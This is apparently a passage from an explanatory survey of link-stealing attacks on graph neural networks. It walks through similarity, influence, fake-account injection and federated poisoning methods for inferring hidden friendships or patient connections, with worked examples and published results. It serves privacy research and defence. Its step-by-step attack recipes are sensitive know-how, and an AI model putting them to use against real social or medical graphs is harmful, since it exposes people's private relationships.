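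Suppose a GNN predicts which of three parties each user of a social network supports. It returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for Eva, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for Finn and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) for Gus. Eva and Finn are friends, and Eva and Gus are not. The measure that worked best for He and colleagues was correlation distance:

d(u, v) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two prediction vectors after subtracting each vector's average entry from all its entries. With three labels, that average is always 1/3. The product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The distance ranges from 0, when a and b point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

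1. Subtracting 1/3 gives (0.367, −0.133, −0.233) for Eva, (0.267, −0.033, −0.233) for Finn and (−0.133, −0.233, 0.367) for Gus.
2. For Eva and Finn, a · b is 0.157 and ‖a‖ ‖b‖ is 0.162. The ratio is 0.968, so the distance is 0.032.
3. For Eva and Gus, a · b is −0.103 and ‖a‖ ‖b‖ is 0.207. The ratio is −0.5, so the distance is 1.5.

With any sensible cut-off, the attacker correctly concludes that Eva knows Finn and doesn't know Gus. But suppose the model returns (0.65, 0.2, 0.15) for Hal, who has never met Eva but has similar politics. The distance between their predictions is 0.002, so the attacker would be even more confident that Eva knows Hal than that she knows Finn. The attack only detects similar predictions, and two people can have similar predictions without being linked.

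He et al. compared eight measures of the distance between two nodes' predictions. Correlation distance did best on all their graphs, followed by cosine distance, which uses the same formula but doesn't subtract each prediction's mean first. On CiteSeer the two had AUCs of 0.959 and 0.946. Correlation distance ignores how confident the model is. For example, the predictions (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) have a correlation distance of 0 but a cosine distance of 0.26. The worst measure, Canberra distance, had an AUC of 0.801. It divides each difference by the sum of the two entries, so a gap between 0.001 and 0.003 counts as much as one between 0.2 and 0.6, and the smallest probabilities are probably mostly noise.

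### Eight attackers

He et al. trained a two-layer GCN on each of eight graphs, three citation graphs and five chemical graphs, using the labels of a random 10% of the nodes. The models are transductive, so the attacker sends only a node's ID, and the prediction already reflects the links around that node. To score the attacks, they took every linked pair and an equal number of random unlinked pairs, reserved half for training attacks, and tested on the other half.

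The next experiments varied whether the attacker also has the nodes' features, some of the graph's links, or a shadow dataset. With or without each of these, there are eight combinations. The table gives the AUC for CiteSeer and for ENZYMES, a chemical graph. For attacks that use a shadow dataset, it gives the result with the best one.

| What the attacker has besides predictions | CiteSeer | ENZYMES |
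|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| Shadow dataset | 0.965 | 0.747 |
| Features | 0.959 | At least 0.635 |
| Some links | 0.973 | 0.882 |
| Some links and a shadow dataset | 0.967 | 0.741 |
| Features and a shadow dataset | 0.969 | 0.685 |
| Features and some links | 0.981 | 0.891 |
| All three | 0.977 | 0.698 |

With predictions alone, the attack also did well on Cora (0.929) and PubMed (0.874). It scored between 0.691 and 0.867 on the other four chemical graphs.

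An attacker who knows no links also has to decide how close two nodes' predictions must be to count as a link. He et al. suggest sorting the distances between predictions into two clusters and treating the pairs in the closer cluster as linked. On CiteSeer, this found 99% of the links with a precision of 0.788. On ENZYMES, it found all of them, but with a precision of 0.501. Half the test pairs were linked, so the method had marked nearly every pair as a link.

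Even where its overall AUC is high, the attack performs poorly on pairs that are all fairly similar. On PubMed, He and colleagues took the half of the pairs with the smallest distances and measured the AUC within narrow distance bands. It was 0.608 for distances below 0.01 and about 0.4, worse than guessing, for distances between 0.02 and 0.04. Some drop is inevitable because the pairs in each band have nearly the same distance. Still, the attack mostly separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones, so it would be little help in telling Eva's friends from strangers like Hal.

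Knowing some of the links helps an attacker most. The attacker uses them to train a small neural network to recognise linked pairs. The network's inputs are the eight distances, combinations of the two vectors' matching entries (such as their average and product), and similar combinations of a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. The experiments generously assumed that the attacker knew half the links, but He and colleagues found that using fewer made little difference.

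Both attacks use the same predictions from the model, so the rise from 0.635 to 0.882 on ENZYMES shows that a low score for a simple distance doesn't mean the predictions are safe. The trained network can also use which labels the two vectors favour. It could therefore learn that nodes with one label often link to nodes with a particular other label, a pattern that a distance measure would miss. The entry-by-entry combinations of the two vectors were its most useful inputs.

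### Borrowing another graph

An attacker who knows no links in the target graph can train on a shadow dataset instead:

1. Train a GNN on the shadow dataset, whose links the attacker knows.
2. Describe each pair of shadow nodes by the eight distances between their predictions and four combinations of their uncertainties.
3. Train a small neural network to recognise linked pairs from these 12 numbers.
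4. Query the target model, calculate the same 12 numbers for each target pair, and apply the network.

The attacker can't feed the prediction vectors directly to the network, because the shadow dataset may have a different number of labels. Attackers with all three kinds of knowledge did worse than those without a shadow dataset for the same reason. To train on both graphs at once, they had to discard the inputs that depend on the number of labels, which lowered the AUC on ENZYMES from 0.891 to 0.698. An attacker who already knows some links would do better to ignore the shadow dataset. *GRID* (2025), a paper on defences, treats the attack that uses features and some known links as the strongest of these attacks.

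For an attacker who knows none of CiteSeer's links, using Cora as a shadow dataset raised the AUC only from 0.959 to 0.965. It helped more with setting the cut-off for predicting a link. Precision rose from 0.788 with clustering to 0.871, though recall fell from 0.991 to 0.958. These figures assume a good choice of shadow dataset. With AIDS, a chemical dataset, the attack on CiteSeer did much worse than with no shadow dataset. Choosing another citation graph is an obvious precaution, but the choice is harder for chemical graphs. The attack on ENZYMES had an AUC of 0.747 with AIDS but 0.514 with DHFR, which is also a chemical dataset.

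### What the features already reveal

An attacker who has the nodes' features can allow for people like Hal by training a reference model, an ordinary neural network that predicts the same labels from the features without using any links. For each pair, the attacker subtracts the distance between the reference model's predictions from the distance between the GNN's. A strongly negative result means that the GNN's predictions for the two people are much more alike than predictions based on their features alone.

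Suppose the reference model returns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for Eva, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for Finn and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for Hal. The distance between Eva and Finn is 1.36 in the reference model and 0.03 in the GNN, which suggests a link. The distance between Eva and Hal is only 0.01 even in the reference model, so a link isn't needed to explain their similar GNN predictions.

This idea comes close to measuring what the model itself reveals, but it didn't give the best score on any of the eight graphs. On all five chemical graphs and one of the citation graphs, comparing the features directly and ignoring the model worked best. Simply comparing the GNN's predictions worked best only on the other two citation graphs. On one of these, CiteSeer, it scored 0.959, against 0.878 for the features alone.

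He and colleagues also compared their attacks with ordinary link prediction, which uses known links to predict unknown ones. They trained a neural network on three numbers for each pair of nodes: how many neighbours the two share, what fraction of their combined neighbours that is, and the product of their numbers of links. Most of the attacks did better than this predictor, and on the chemical graph COX2 all eight did. But the predictor didn't use the nodes' features. An attacker who has both the features and some links could combine them without querying the model, and He and colleagues don't report how well that works.

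### When the query leaves out the link

Wu, He and colleagues (2024; not the Wu and colleagues who wrote *LINKTELLER*) tested that combination in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*. They also removed the most direct way a link can leak.

A link can affect a prediction in two ways. The model may pass values along it when answering a query, as in the four-person graph, and the link may also have influenced the model's parameters during training. Both happen in He and colleagues' transductive tests. *Lethe* (2026), which uses link inference to check whether a model has forgotten deleted links, separates the two effects by leaving those links out of the graph used for queries. Otherwise the attack would score well through message passing even if the model had learned nothing from them.

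In the tests by Wu, He and colleagues, the model is inductive and the attacker supplies the links with each query. The attacker doesn't know whether the two target nodes are linked, so the queries always omit that link. In the most restricted version, the attacker knows no links and sends each node alone, so the prediction depends only on the node's own features and the model's parameters. In the other versions, the attacker also sends the links among nodes up to one or two steps away from the targets.

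The researchers used six graphs, only one of which, LastFM, represents people. They split each graph in half, gave the attacker one half as a shadow dataset, and trained the target model on 80% of the nodes in the other half. The attacker trained a network on the shadow half and tried to find links in the target's training graph. The test again had equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

Three baselines don't query the target model. One uses features, one uses the same three link-prediction numbers as He and colleagues, and one uses both. The table shows the best AUC of each kind when the target model is GraphSAGE.

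| Graph | Best baseline without the model | Predictions alone | Predictions combined with features, known links or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (a version with 2,995 papers) | 0.820 | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| PubMed | 0.889 | 0.809 | 0.939 |
| DBLP (citations) | 0.804 | 0.822 | 0.929 |
| Amazon photo products | 0.930 | 0.898 | 0.968 |
| Amazon computer products | 0.932 | 0.845 | 0.956 |
| LastFM | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.930 |

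Predictions alone did worse than the best baseline on three graphs and about as well as it on LastFM. Combining them with the attacker's other knowledge beat the best baseline on every graph, by 0.065 on average. The gain on LastFM, probably the most relevant figure here for friendships, was 0.064. That is much smaller than the gap between 0.930 and the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Even these gains may be overstated, because the baselines are weak and better-trained ones would shrink the gains. The baseline that uses both features and known links should do at least as well as the one that uses only known links, but it scored lower on Cora (0.769 against 0.820) and on the Amazon computer graph (0.863 against 0.932).

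None of the three baselines tests whether the attacker could find links as well without querying the target model. The attacker has already trained a GNN on the shadow half of the same graph, and could run the target nodes through that instead. Its predictions would probably be similar to the target model's. If they were as useful for finding links, most of the apparent leak would come from knowing how features relate to labels in this sort of graph, and wouldn't depend on the target's own links.

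Wu, He and colleagues also tested the attacks that rely on predictions when the model returned only the predicted label. The attacks lost at most 5.8% on DBLP and PubMed, and changed only slightly on the other four graphs. The researchers suggest homophily as a reason. If so, the attacks largely check whether two nodes have the same predicted label.

The best evidence that these models leak more than people's features already reveal comes from links between dissimilar nodes. Wu, He and colleagues sorted the true links into ten groups by how similar the two nodes' features were. On LastFM, the baselines that use features did much worse in the least similar groups, while the attacks that use predictions stayed fairly stable. The researchers call links that their attack finds and a baseline misses "surprising", and suggest that the model may have memorised some of them. These would be the most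 worrying leaks, since nobody would guess those friendships from the profiles. But the way the links were grouped explains some of the difference, because a baseline that looks for similar features will do badly on links chosen for having dissimilar ones.

The attacks still work when the attacker knows fairly little. Attackers who knew the links within two steps did hardly better than those who knew only the links within one, and a shadow dataset from a different kind of graph usually worked about as well. Cutting the shadow dataset to a tenth of its size hurt the attacks more on LastFM, where the AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.727.

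### Language models as the classifier

All these attacks use a distance or a small neural network to decide whether two nodes are linked. In *Large Language Models for Link Stealing Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Guan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Vicuna-7B, instead. They gave it the titles and abstracts of two papers and the GNN's prediction for each, and asked whether the papers were linked. Without further training, the language model answered that it couldn't tell, so the researchers fine-tuned it in two ways.

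In the paper's "white-box" setting, the attacker knows some of the links (2,000 in Cora, for example) but not the GNN's parameters. The attacker fine-tunes the language model on these links and an equal number of unlinked pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method classified correctly, where guessing would score about 50%. Ogbn-arxiv is a citation graph of 169,343 papers.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Ogbn-arxiv |
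|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, features only | 80.5 | 77.8 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
| Small network, predictions only | 87.3 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| Small network, both | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 91.2 |
| Language model, text and predictions | 90.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 97.5 |

The language model outperforms the other methods on every graph, but it also has more information. The other methods use only numerical features, whereas the language model is given the abstracts, and two abstracts on the same narrow subject are a good sign of a citation. Its original training data may also have included some of these papers, along with their reference lists. Guan and colleagues don't report results for the same language model fine-tuned on the text alone, which would be needed to show what the GNN's predictions add. The largest gain over a small network trained on predictions was on PubMed, where those predictions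 cover only three labels, so the text probably accounts for much of that gain.

In their black-box setting, the attacker knows no links, so they fine-tune the language model to predict whether two papers belong to the same category, then use it to predict links. It was right for 86.8% of pairs on Cora and 90.5% on CiteSeer, slightly better than the best simple distance on each (86.5% and 88.4%). This is more evidence that a model that is good at detecting shared topics can appear to be good at detecting links, at least when half the test pairs are linked and the rest are random. The gain was larger on ogbn-arxiv, at 88.3% against 77.8%. On PubMed, the language model scored 79.4%, well below the 84.9% that a simple distance reached by combining features and predictions. The comparison slightly favours the simple distances, because the researchers report the best of eight for each graph, and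 an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one that was.

A language model can also read prediction vectors of any length, so one attack model can work on graphs with different numbers of labels. *Large Language Models Merging for Enhancing the Link Stealing Attack* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to combine the work of several attackers who won't share their data. Each attacker fine-tunes a copy of the same language model on a different graph and shares only the changes to its parameters. The method discards some of each copy's changes, scales up the rest and adds them together, giving more weight to graphs on which the other copies perform poorly. The merged model was right for 93.3% of pairs on average, against 93.8% for four separate models each tested on its own graph. The copy trained only on Cora was right for 77.3% of pairs on PubMed. Merging therefore makes attacks more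 convenient but not more accurate on a graph for which the attacker already has training links.

### Cleaning up a rough guess

In *DM4Steal*, Chen, Ma and Zheng (2024) tried to fix a different weakness. Message passing also makes friends of friends look alike, so attacks based on similarity tend to report links between people who merely share a friend. The usual tests hardly penalise this mistake because they use random unlinked pairs, which seldom share a friend in a large graph.

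Their method starts with a rough reconstruction of the graph from an existing attack, then improves it with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to remove noise from data. The diffusion model trains on known links, a shadow dataset or both to learn what a realistic table of links looks like, then treats the rough reconstruction as a noisy graph and cleans it up. The method needs some links to train on, so an attacker who has only predictions can't use it.

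The diffusion model's effect is uneven. When the attacker had only a shadow dataset, it raised the AUC of He and colleagues' attack from 0.851 to 0.948 on PubMed and from 0.708 to 0.918 on ENZYMES, but lowered it from 0.593 to 0.570 on AIDS. When the attacker had only some known links, it lowered the same attack's AUC on Cora (from 0.954 to 0.925) and CiteSeer (from 0.973 to 0.905). Chen and colleagues do better in most of their comparisons by choosing among several starting attacks, but a real attacker would have to choose without knowing which would work best.

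### Newer models and less similar friends

He and colleagues' simple distance attack still works on newer kinds of GNN. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* applied it to GNNs whose features come from language models and generally found higher AUCs than with simpler text features. On the citation graph Tape-Arxiv23, features from the language model Linq-Embed-Mistral moved linked papers closer together and unlinked papers further apart. They also raised the GNN's accuracy at its task from 55.4% to 71.4%. An operator who upgrades a model's features to improve accuracy may also make the links in its graph easier to infer. But richer text features would also help an attacker who only compares the texts, so the increase in AUC doesn't show how much more the GNN itself reveals.

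The similarity attack depends on linked nodes being alike, and in some graphs they usually aren't. In a dating network, for example, most links may join people of different genders. *Beyond Homophily* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied several GNN designs on nine graphs of both kinds and found that how much a model leaks depends on how well its design suits the graph, not just on the graph itself. Where linked nodes tend to have different labels, comparing labels was an unreliable way to find links. Averaging several clues, such as features and predictions, often helped little or made the attack less effective.

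One attack doesn't assume that linked nodes are similar. It searches for a set of links that would make the GNN produce the outputs the attacker has seen, and it can favour links between nodes with different predicted labels. It beat earlier attacks by the widest relative margin on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. However, the attacker needs more than a list of predictions, because the attack involves running candidate graphs through the trained model and comparing the results.

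## What more can an attacker learn by changing inputs or adding accounts?

Attacks that only compare predictions mistake strangers with similar profiles for friends. An attacker who can change something in the graph can test for connections more directly, by slightly altering one person's features and checking whose predictions change. Predictions will change for people connected to that person, but not for people who merely resemble them. Wu and colleagues used this test to find most of the links in samples of Twitch users, where comparing predictions found almost none. Later attacks need much less access because the attackers open accounts of their own. The attacks vary widely in how easily a service could notice them.

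In the four-person graph, Ana is friends with Ben, Ben is friends with Cal, and Dee has no friends. Suppose the attacker raises Ana's feature by 10%, from 1 to 1.1, and changes nothing else.

| | After two layers, before the change | After two layers, after the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.042 |
| Ben | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.028 |
| Cal | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.017 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

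Dee's value stays at 0 because no path connects her to Ana, and it would stay at 0 even if they had the same profile. Ben's value changes more than Cal's because the change to Ana's feature can reach Ben in two ways. It can pass to Ben in the first layer and stay there, or stay with Ana in the first layer and pass to Ben in the second. To reach Cal, it has to move in both layers. Any cut-off between 0.017 and 0.028 separates Ben, who is Ana's friend, from Cal and Dee, whom she doesn't know.

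Researchers define one node's influence on another as the size of this effect divided by the size of the change. Ana's influence is 0.278 on Ben and 0.167 on Cal.

### How far a change can travel

Wu and colleagues prove that in a graph convolutional network (GCN) with k layers, a node has no influence on any node more than k links away. The proof follows the change through the GCN's formula:

1. At the start, only one row of the feature table differs, the one for the altered node.
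2. Multiplying by the weights W mixes the numbers within each row but never moves anything between rows, so still only one row differs.
3. Multiplying by the table of links adds each node's row to its neighbours' rows. Now the rows of the altered node and its direct neighbours can differ.
4. The nonlinear function σ treats each number separately, so it can't spread the difference to another row.
5. Each further layer repeats steps 2 to 4 and extends the difference by one link.

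Against a one-layer GCN, this makes the attacker nearly certain, because any change in a node's prediction proves a link. With two layers, a change proves only that the nodes are at most two links apart. That is still very useful in a sparse graph, where the attacker can immediately rule out most pairs because they are further apart.

The hard part is telling friends from friends of friends. Wu and colleagues expect direct neighbours to have more influence in practice, because training tends to produce weights that favour them, but they say that nothing guarantees it. A small change to the example shows how it can fail. Suppose Ana and Cal share three friends instead of one: Ben and two newcomers, none of whom has any other friends. Ana's influence on Cal rises to 0.25, because the change now has three routes to him, while her influence on Ben falls to 0.194. An attacker who ranked people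 by influence would conclude that Ana knows Cal before concluding that she knows Ben. (With two shared friends, the influences would tie at 0.222.)

### Changing everyone's features in turn

Wu and colleagues built their attack, LinkTeller, for the internet firm with two divisions. The attacker is the division that holds users' features and queries a model that runs over the other division's hidden links. The attack has five steps:

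1. Query the model about all the users of interest and save the predictions.
2. Multiply one user's features by 1 + Δ, where Δ is a small number, and query the model about everyone again.
3. For each other user, subtract the old prediction from the new one and divide by Δ. The length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the altered user's influence on that person.
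4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every user of interest.
5. Rank all pairs by influence and mark the top m as linked, where m is the number of pairs multiplied by the attacker's guess at the graph's density.

Multiplying a 0 by 1 + Δ leaves it at 0, so in the four-person graph this method could measure only Ana's influence. Nodes in real graphs usually have at least a few nonzero features.

In the main test, Wu and colleagues trained a GCN on the Spanish Twitch graph, drew 500 users at random from the Russian one, and attacked every pair among them. They repeated this with three different draws. Roughly 500 of the 124,750 pairs, or about 0.4%, were linked. When the attacker knew this density, LinkTeller had a precision of 71.8% and a recall of 78.5%. An attacker who compared predictions instead found almost no links, and one who compared features had a precision and recall of about 1%.

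An attacker would seldom know the exact density, so Wu and colleagues also tested wrong guesses.

| Guessed density | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true density | 95.1 | 26.0 |
| Half | 87.9 | 48.1 |
| Correct | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Twice | 43.5 | 95.0 |
| Four times | 22.5 | 98.1 |

A wrong guess changes how many pairs the attacker marks as linked but not how the pairs are ranked. The ranking is very good, with almost all the links among the top 1.6% or so of pairs by influence. An attacker who wants only a few reliable links can guess low on purpose. One who already knows that two users are friends can start with a low guess and raise it until the attack marks that pair.

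LinkTeller also did well on the French Twitch graph, with 84.1% precision and 78.2% recall, and on a collection of protein graphs, where both were around 90%. On a graph of Flickr images, both were only about a third. Wu and colleagues suggest that the GCN had learned little from such a sparse graph. The Flickr figures are also very uncertain, because a random sample of 500 images contained only about a dozen links.

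The type of GNN matters more. On the protein graphs, LinkTeller's precision fell from 89.5% against a GCN to 12.7% against a graph attention network. An attention network may learn to give a real neighbour almost no weight, and that neighbour then has almost no influence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attention network had three layers and the GCN probably had two, and an extra layer lets more distant nodes influence each other.

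LinkTeller needs no known links, no shadow dataset, and no information about the model except that it is a GNN. But the attacker must control the features of every user of interest and see all their predictions as numbers, because Wu and colleagues have no version that works with labels alone. The model must also process the users together, since otherwise changing one person's features can't affect anyone else's prediction. The attack is harder on models that pick neighbours at random, such as GraphSAGE, because their predictions differ between queries even when the attacker changes nothing.

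The attack is also easy to spot. In Wu and colleagues' version, the attacker sends 1,000 queries about the same people to cover 500 users, slightly altering one person's features in half of the queries. (Saving the first set of predictions would cut the total to 501.) They acknowledge that this pattern easily distinguishes the attacker from an ordinary customer. The altered features can also look wrong. In Cora, for example, every feature is 0 or 1, so a value of 1.1 can't be genuine.

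### Adding an account

Outsiders on a social network can open accounts and make friends, even though they can't edit other people's profiles. *Devil in Disguise* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this. According to Song and colleagues, the attacker adds an account whose features are all 0 and measures its influence on others.

Adding an empty profile can change a GNN's outputs because many GNNs average over neighbours, and including a 0 changes the average. Suppose the attacker creates Zed, with a feature of 0, and makes him a friend of Ana. After two layers, Ben's value falls from 0.278 to 0.222, while Cal's stays at exactly 0.167. Zed affects Ben through Ana's average, but he is three links from Cal, and two layers carry information only two links.

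In this example, adding an account separates friends from friends of friends better than changing Ana's own feature, which also changed Cal's output. This is because Zed is one link further from Cal than Ana is, and the advantage would disappear in a model with three layers. It is also less clear-cut with the exact GCN weights, because the number of friends Ana has affects how much weight her friends give her. Adding Zed therefore has some effect on Cal's output too.

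Song and colleagues tested this infiltration attack on seven graphs, measuring how well it distinguished each target's neighbours from people two links away. AUC ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 against GCNs and from 0.85 to 0.95 against graph attention networks. The attack can't work against a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' values instead of averaging them, because adding 0 to a sum leaves it unchanged.

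Infiltration needs far less access than LinkTeller. The attacker controls a few accounts and their links, and sees the features and predictions of only a limited number of nodes. The attack is probably also harder to notice, since many real new users have nearly empty profiles. But the attacker has to compare predictions before and after a change, which works only if nobody else changes that part of the graph in the meantime.

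*Node Injection Link Stealing Attack*, by Zari, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, describes an attacker who can see the model's predictions for everyone of interest. The attacker saves these predictions, links one new account to the target, and queries the model again. The people whose predictions changed most are probably the target's friends. One new account can therefore reveal a person's full list of friends, but mapping the whole network this way would require a new link to every member.

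The attack's success depends heavily on the new account's profile. The table gives the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is high only when both are high.

| Profile of the new account | Twitch (French) | Twitch (Russian) | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature set to 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Highest value of each feature among nodes in other categories | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
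| Copy of a node the model confidently puts in another category | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Copy of the target | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Every feature set to 0 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LinkTeller, for comparison | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The most effective profiles are also the most conspicuous. On Twitch, an account with every feature set to 1 would be recorded as liking every game and living in every location, so a service could reject it automatically. A profile copied from a node that the model confidently puts in another category looks normal and still beats LinkTeller on all three graphs, which makes it the most worrying option. An empty profile is the least conspicuous but does worse than LinkTeller on both Twitch graphs.

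These scores are somewhat generous because Zari and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 score, which an attacker couldn't do without already knowing the answers. They suggest that a real attacker would estimate the number of friends instead. The largest improvement, from 0.32 to 1.00 on Flickr, is the least certain because they followed Wu and colleagues' set-up, in which a random sample of Flickr images has very few links.

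On the citation graphs Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, adding a node brought little benefit, since both this attack and LinkTeller had precision and recall of at least 97%. Comparing predictions reached between 79% and 90%, much better than on Twitch. These models were transductive, as in He and colleagues' experiments. LinkTeller's tests on these graphs also followed their procedure of using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, which makes the task much easier than searching every pair in a sample.

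Zari and colleagues compare adding the account to sending a friend request. On a site where friendships are mutual, the target would have to accept the request, and the attacker may then be able to read the friend list on the target's profile, unless the target has hidden it. The attack is therefore a greater threat where people can create links without the other party's approval, for example by following someone, making a payment or booking an appointment.

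*CGP* (Tian, Hu and Ye, 2024) also studies an attacker who sets up malicious nodes, this time to poison the graph so that the GNN's predictions reveal more about its links.

### When the attacker can't query the targets

Song and colleagues designed the GNNBleed attacks for an ordinary user, such as the clinic that wants to know whether one of its patients also sees another provider. The clinic can't look up the model's prediction for the patient or the provider, so it has to change an input on one side of the pair and check whether a prediction on the other side changes.

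To test whether a target and a candidate are linked, the attacker adds three accounts:

- The receiver is linked to the target.
- The sender is linked to the candidate.
- The anchor is also linked to the candidate.

The attacker saves the predictions for the receiver and the anchor, multiplies the sender's features by 1 + α, where α is usually 0.1, and checks both predictions again. The change has to cross three links to reach the receiver if the target and the candidate are linked, and four if they only share a friend. The anchor is always two links from the sender.

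The first of Song and colleagues' two scores uses the size of the changes:

magnitude score = (size of the receiver's change) / (size of the anchor's change)

Dividing by the anchor's change corrects for how strongly the candidate passes on the sender's signal. If an attention network gives the sender very little weight, the receiver hardly changes even when the target and candidate are linked. The anchor hardly changes either, so the ratio stays informative.

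In the four-person graph, suppose the model averages for four layers and the attacker's target is Ana. The score is 0.38 when the candidate is Ben but 0.08 when it is Cal, because Ana and Cal are connected only through Ben.

With a three-layer model, the second score would be exactly 0, and the attacker would have a perfect test. With a two-layer model, both scores would be 0, because a change can't cross three links in two layers. Song and colleagues mostly tested four-layer models, but also report results for three layers. The two-layer GCNs used in many other privacy experiments would reveal nothing to this attacker. VK's friend recommender gathers information from only two steps away, so it would probably be safe from this attack too.

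For each of 100 random targets, the attack had to distinguish direct neighbours from people exactly two links away, which is harder than distinguishing them from random strangers. The table gives the AUC on the graph of LastFM listeners. "No anchor" is an otherwise similar attack that uses only the size of the receiver's change.

| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | Graph attention | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
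| GNNBleed, magnitude score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GNNBleed, direction score | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| No anchor | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| LinkTeller | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Infiltration | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | Doesn't work |

The anchor accounts for most of GNNBleed's success on LastFM. On several other graphs, the attack without an anchor already had an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 against most models, so the anchor could add little. With LinkTeller, the attacker sees and controls far more than with GNNBleed, but the attack does worse on attention networks and GINs because it doesn't correct for how each node passes on a signal. On all seven graphs, the magnitude score gave an F1 above 0.8, while attacks that compare predictions had an F1 of about 0.2.

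For these F1 scores, Song and colleagues told the attacker how many of the pairs were linked. They also tried more realistic cut-offs on LastFM, set separately for each target because any one change has less effect on well-connected people. With these cut-offs, an attacker who already knew a fifth of the target's friends missed about a third of the friendships (65% to 70% recall), but at least 94% of the friendships the attacker reported were real (precision).

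### When the graph keeps changing

On a live service, other people add friends and edit their profiles between the attacker's two queries. If the receiver's prediction changes, the attacker can't tell whether the sender or someone else caused it, so the size of the change is a poor clue.

Song and colleagues' second score uses the pattern of the changes instead. A change in a prediction vector is a list of numbers, such as +0.02 for one label and -0.01 for each of two others.

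direction score = 1 − (distance between the receiver's change and the anchor's change)

If the target and candidate are linked, the receiver and the anchor get similar signals from the same part of the graph, so their predictions should change similarly. Other people's activity nearby affects both, so it distorts this score less than one based on the size of the changes. To reduce the noise further, the attacker repeats the test up to 15 times and joins the changes into one list before comparing them.

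Song and colleagues divided the recorded histories of two test graphs into weekly snapshots. One graph shows flights between airports, and the other shows the emergency contacts of a financial service's users. Song and colleagues also artificially changed LastFM and the English Twitch graph, altering every user's features by up to 2% and adding nodes and links around each target. On changing graphs, the direction score reached an F1 of up to 0.8, compared with only about 0.2 for earlier attacks. Its F1 fell to about 0.4 when the links around a target changed very quickly, which was still better than the attacks that use magnitude.

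On the two graphs with real histories, Song and colleagues found that attacks using magnitude performed poorly on nodes affected by changes, while the direction score remained robust. The magnitude attacks appeared to work well across all nodes because the graph was effectively static for the many nodes that hadn't changed during the test. An attacker who can act quickly, or when the graph is changing little, can therefore use the simpler magnitude score.

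GNNBleed is harder to notice than LinkTeller in some ways. The attacker queries only their own accounts and edits only their own profiles. When Song and colleagues ran tools that estimate which nodes matter most to a prediction, the tools rarely ranked the added accounts near the top. But the attack needs about three new links for every pair it tests, so checking 1,000 pairs would leave around 3,000 links from a handful of accounts. The attack also makes the model less accurate for people close to the added accounts.

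The profile edits may be the clearest sign of an attack, especially when the graph is changing. In the main tests on artificially changing graphs, the attacker doubled the sender's features while other users' features changed by at most 2%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that effective attacks often need larger changes than the graph would undergo naturally. They suggest spreading the changes over several accounts but leave this to future work.

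The attacker must also be able to link accounts to both the target and the candidate. This is plausible in the healthcare example, where a clinic can invent a patient and book an appointment. On a site with mutual friendships, both people would have to accept requests from strangers. Many commercial systems, including VK's, also sample neighbours at random. If the sample leaves out the attacker's accounts, their signal is not passed on. Song and colleagues found that the magnitude score fails under this sampling, while the direction score works better unless the model samples very few neighbours.

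### Poisoning a jointly trained model

The attacks so far change the data given to a finished model. In federated learning, a participant can also change what the model learns during training. *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. In its example, several hospitals jointly train a GNN on their patients' data, and one hospital wants to know whether two patients are connected, for instance as family members. The two patients' records may be held by different hospitals.

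The malicious hospital waits until training has nearly finished, so that the model's predictions are fairly stable. It then poisons one patient's record in its own data, trains on it, and sends its update to the central server, which combines the updates from all the hospitals. It queries the new joint model and checks whose predictions have shifted. Predictions for people linked to the poisoned patient should shift more than others, because message passing connects those people to the poisoned record during training.

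The hospital can poison the record in two ways. In the first, it gives the patient a false label. This requires only that it control its own data and be able to query the joint model, without seeing the model's parameters. In the second, called gradient ascent, the hospital also changes its training procedure so that the model gets worse at predicting this patient. This requires control over the update it sends and access to the joint model's parameters. In one test on the citation graph CiteSeer, gradient ascent had a precision of 91% and a recall of 92%. Yang and colleagues report that in most settings both methods were more precise than LinkTeller and He and colleagues' attack.

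CiteSeer contains papers, so these figures don't show how well a hospital could find connections between patients. The signal may also be less clear than in attacks on a finished model, where changing one node's features can't affect predictions for nodes too far away. Poisoning changes the model's weights, which every node shares, so predictions may shift a little even for people with no path to the poisoned patient. The attacker has to rely on predictions for linked people shifting noticeably more.

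This attack could be very hard to detect from outside. The poisoned record never leaves the malicious hospital, and the other hospitals have no right to inspect it. Even if someone found it, the false label could pass for a clerical error. The server receives only the hospital's update, where gradient ascent would probably stand out more than one wrong label because it raises the loss that the other participants are trying to reduce.

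## Can an outsider tell whether a person's record was used in training?

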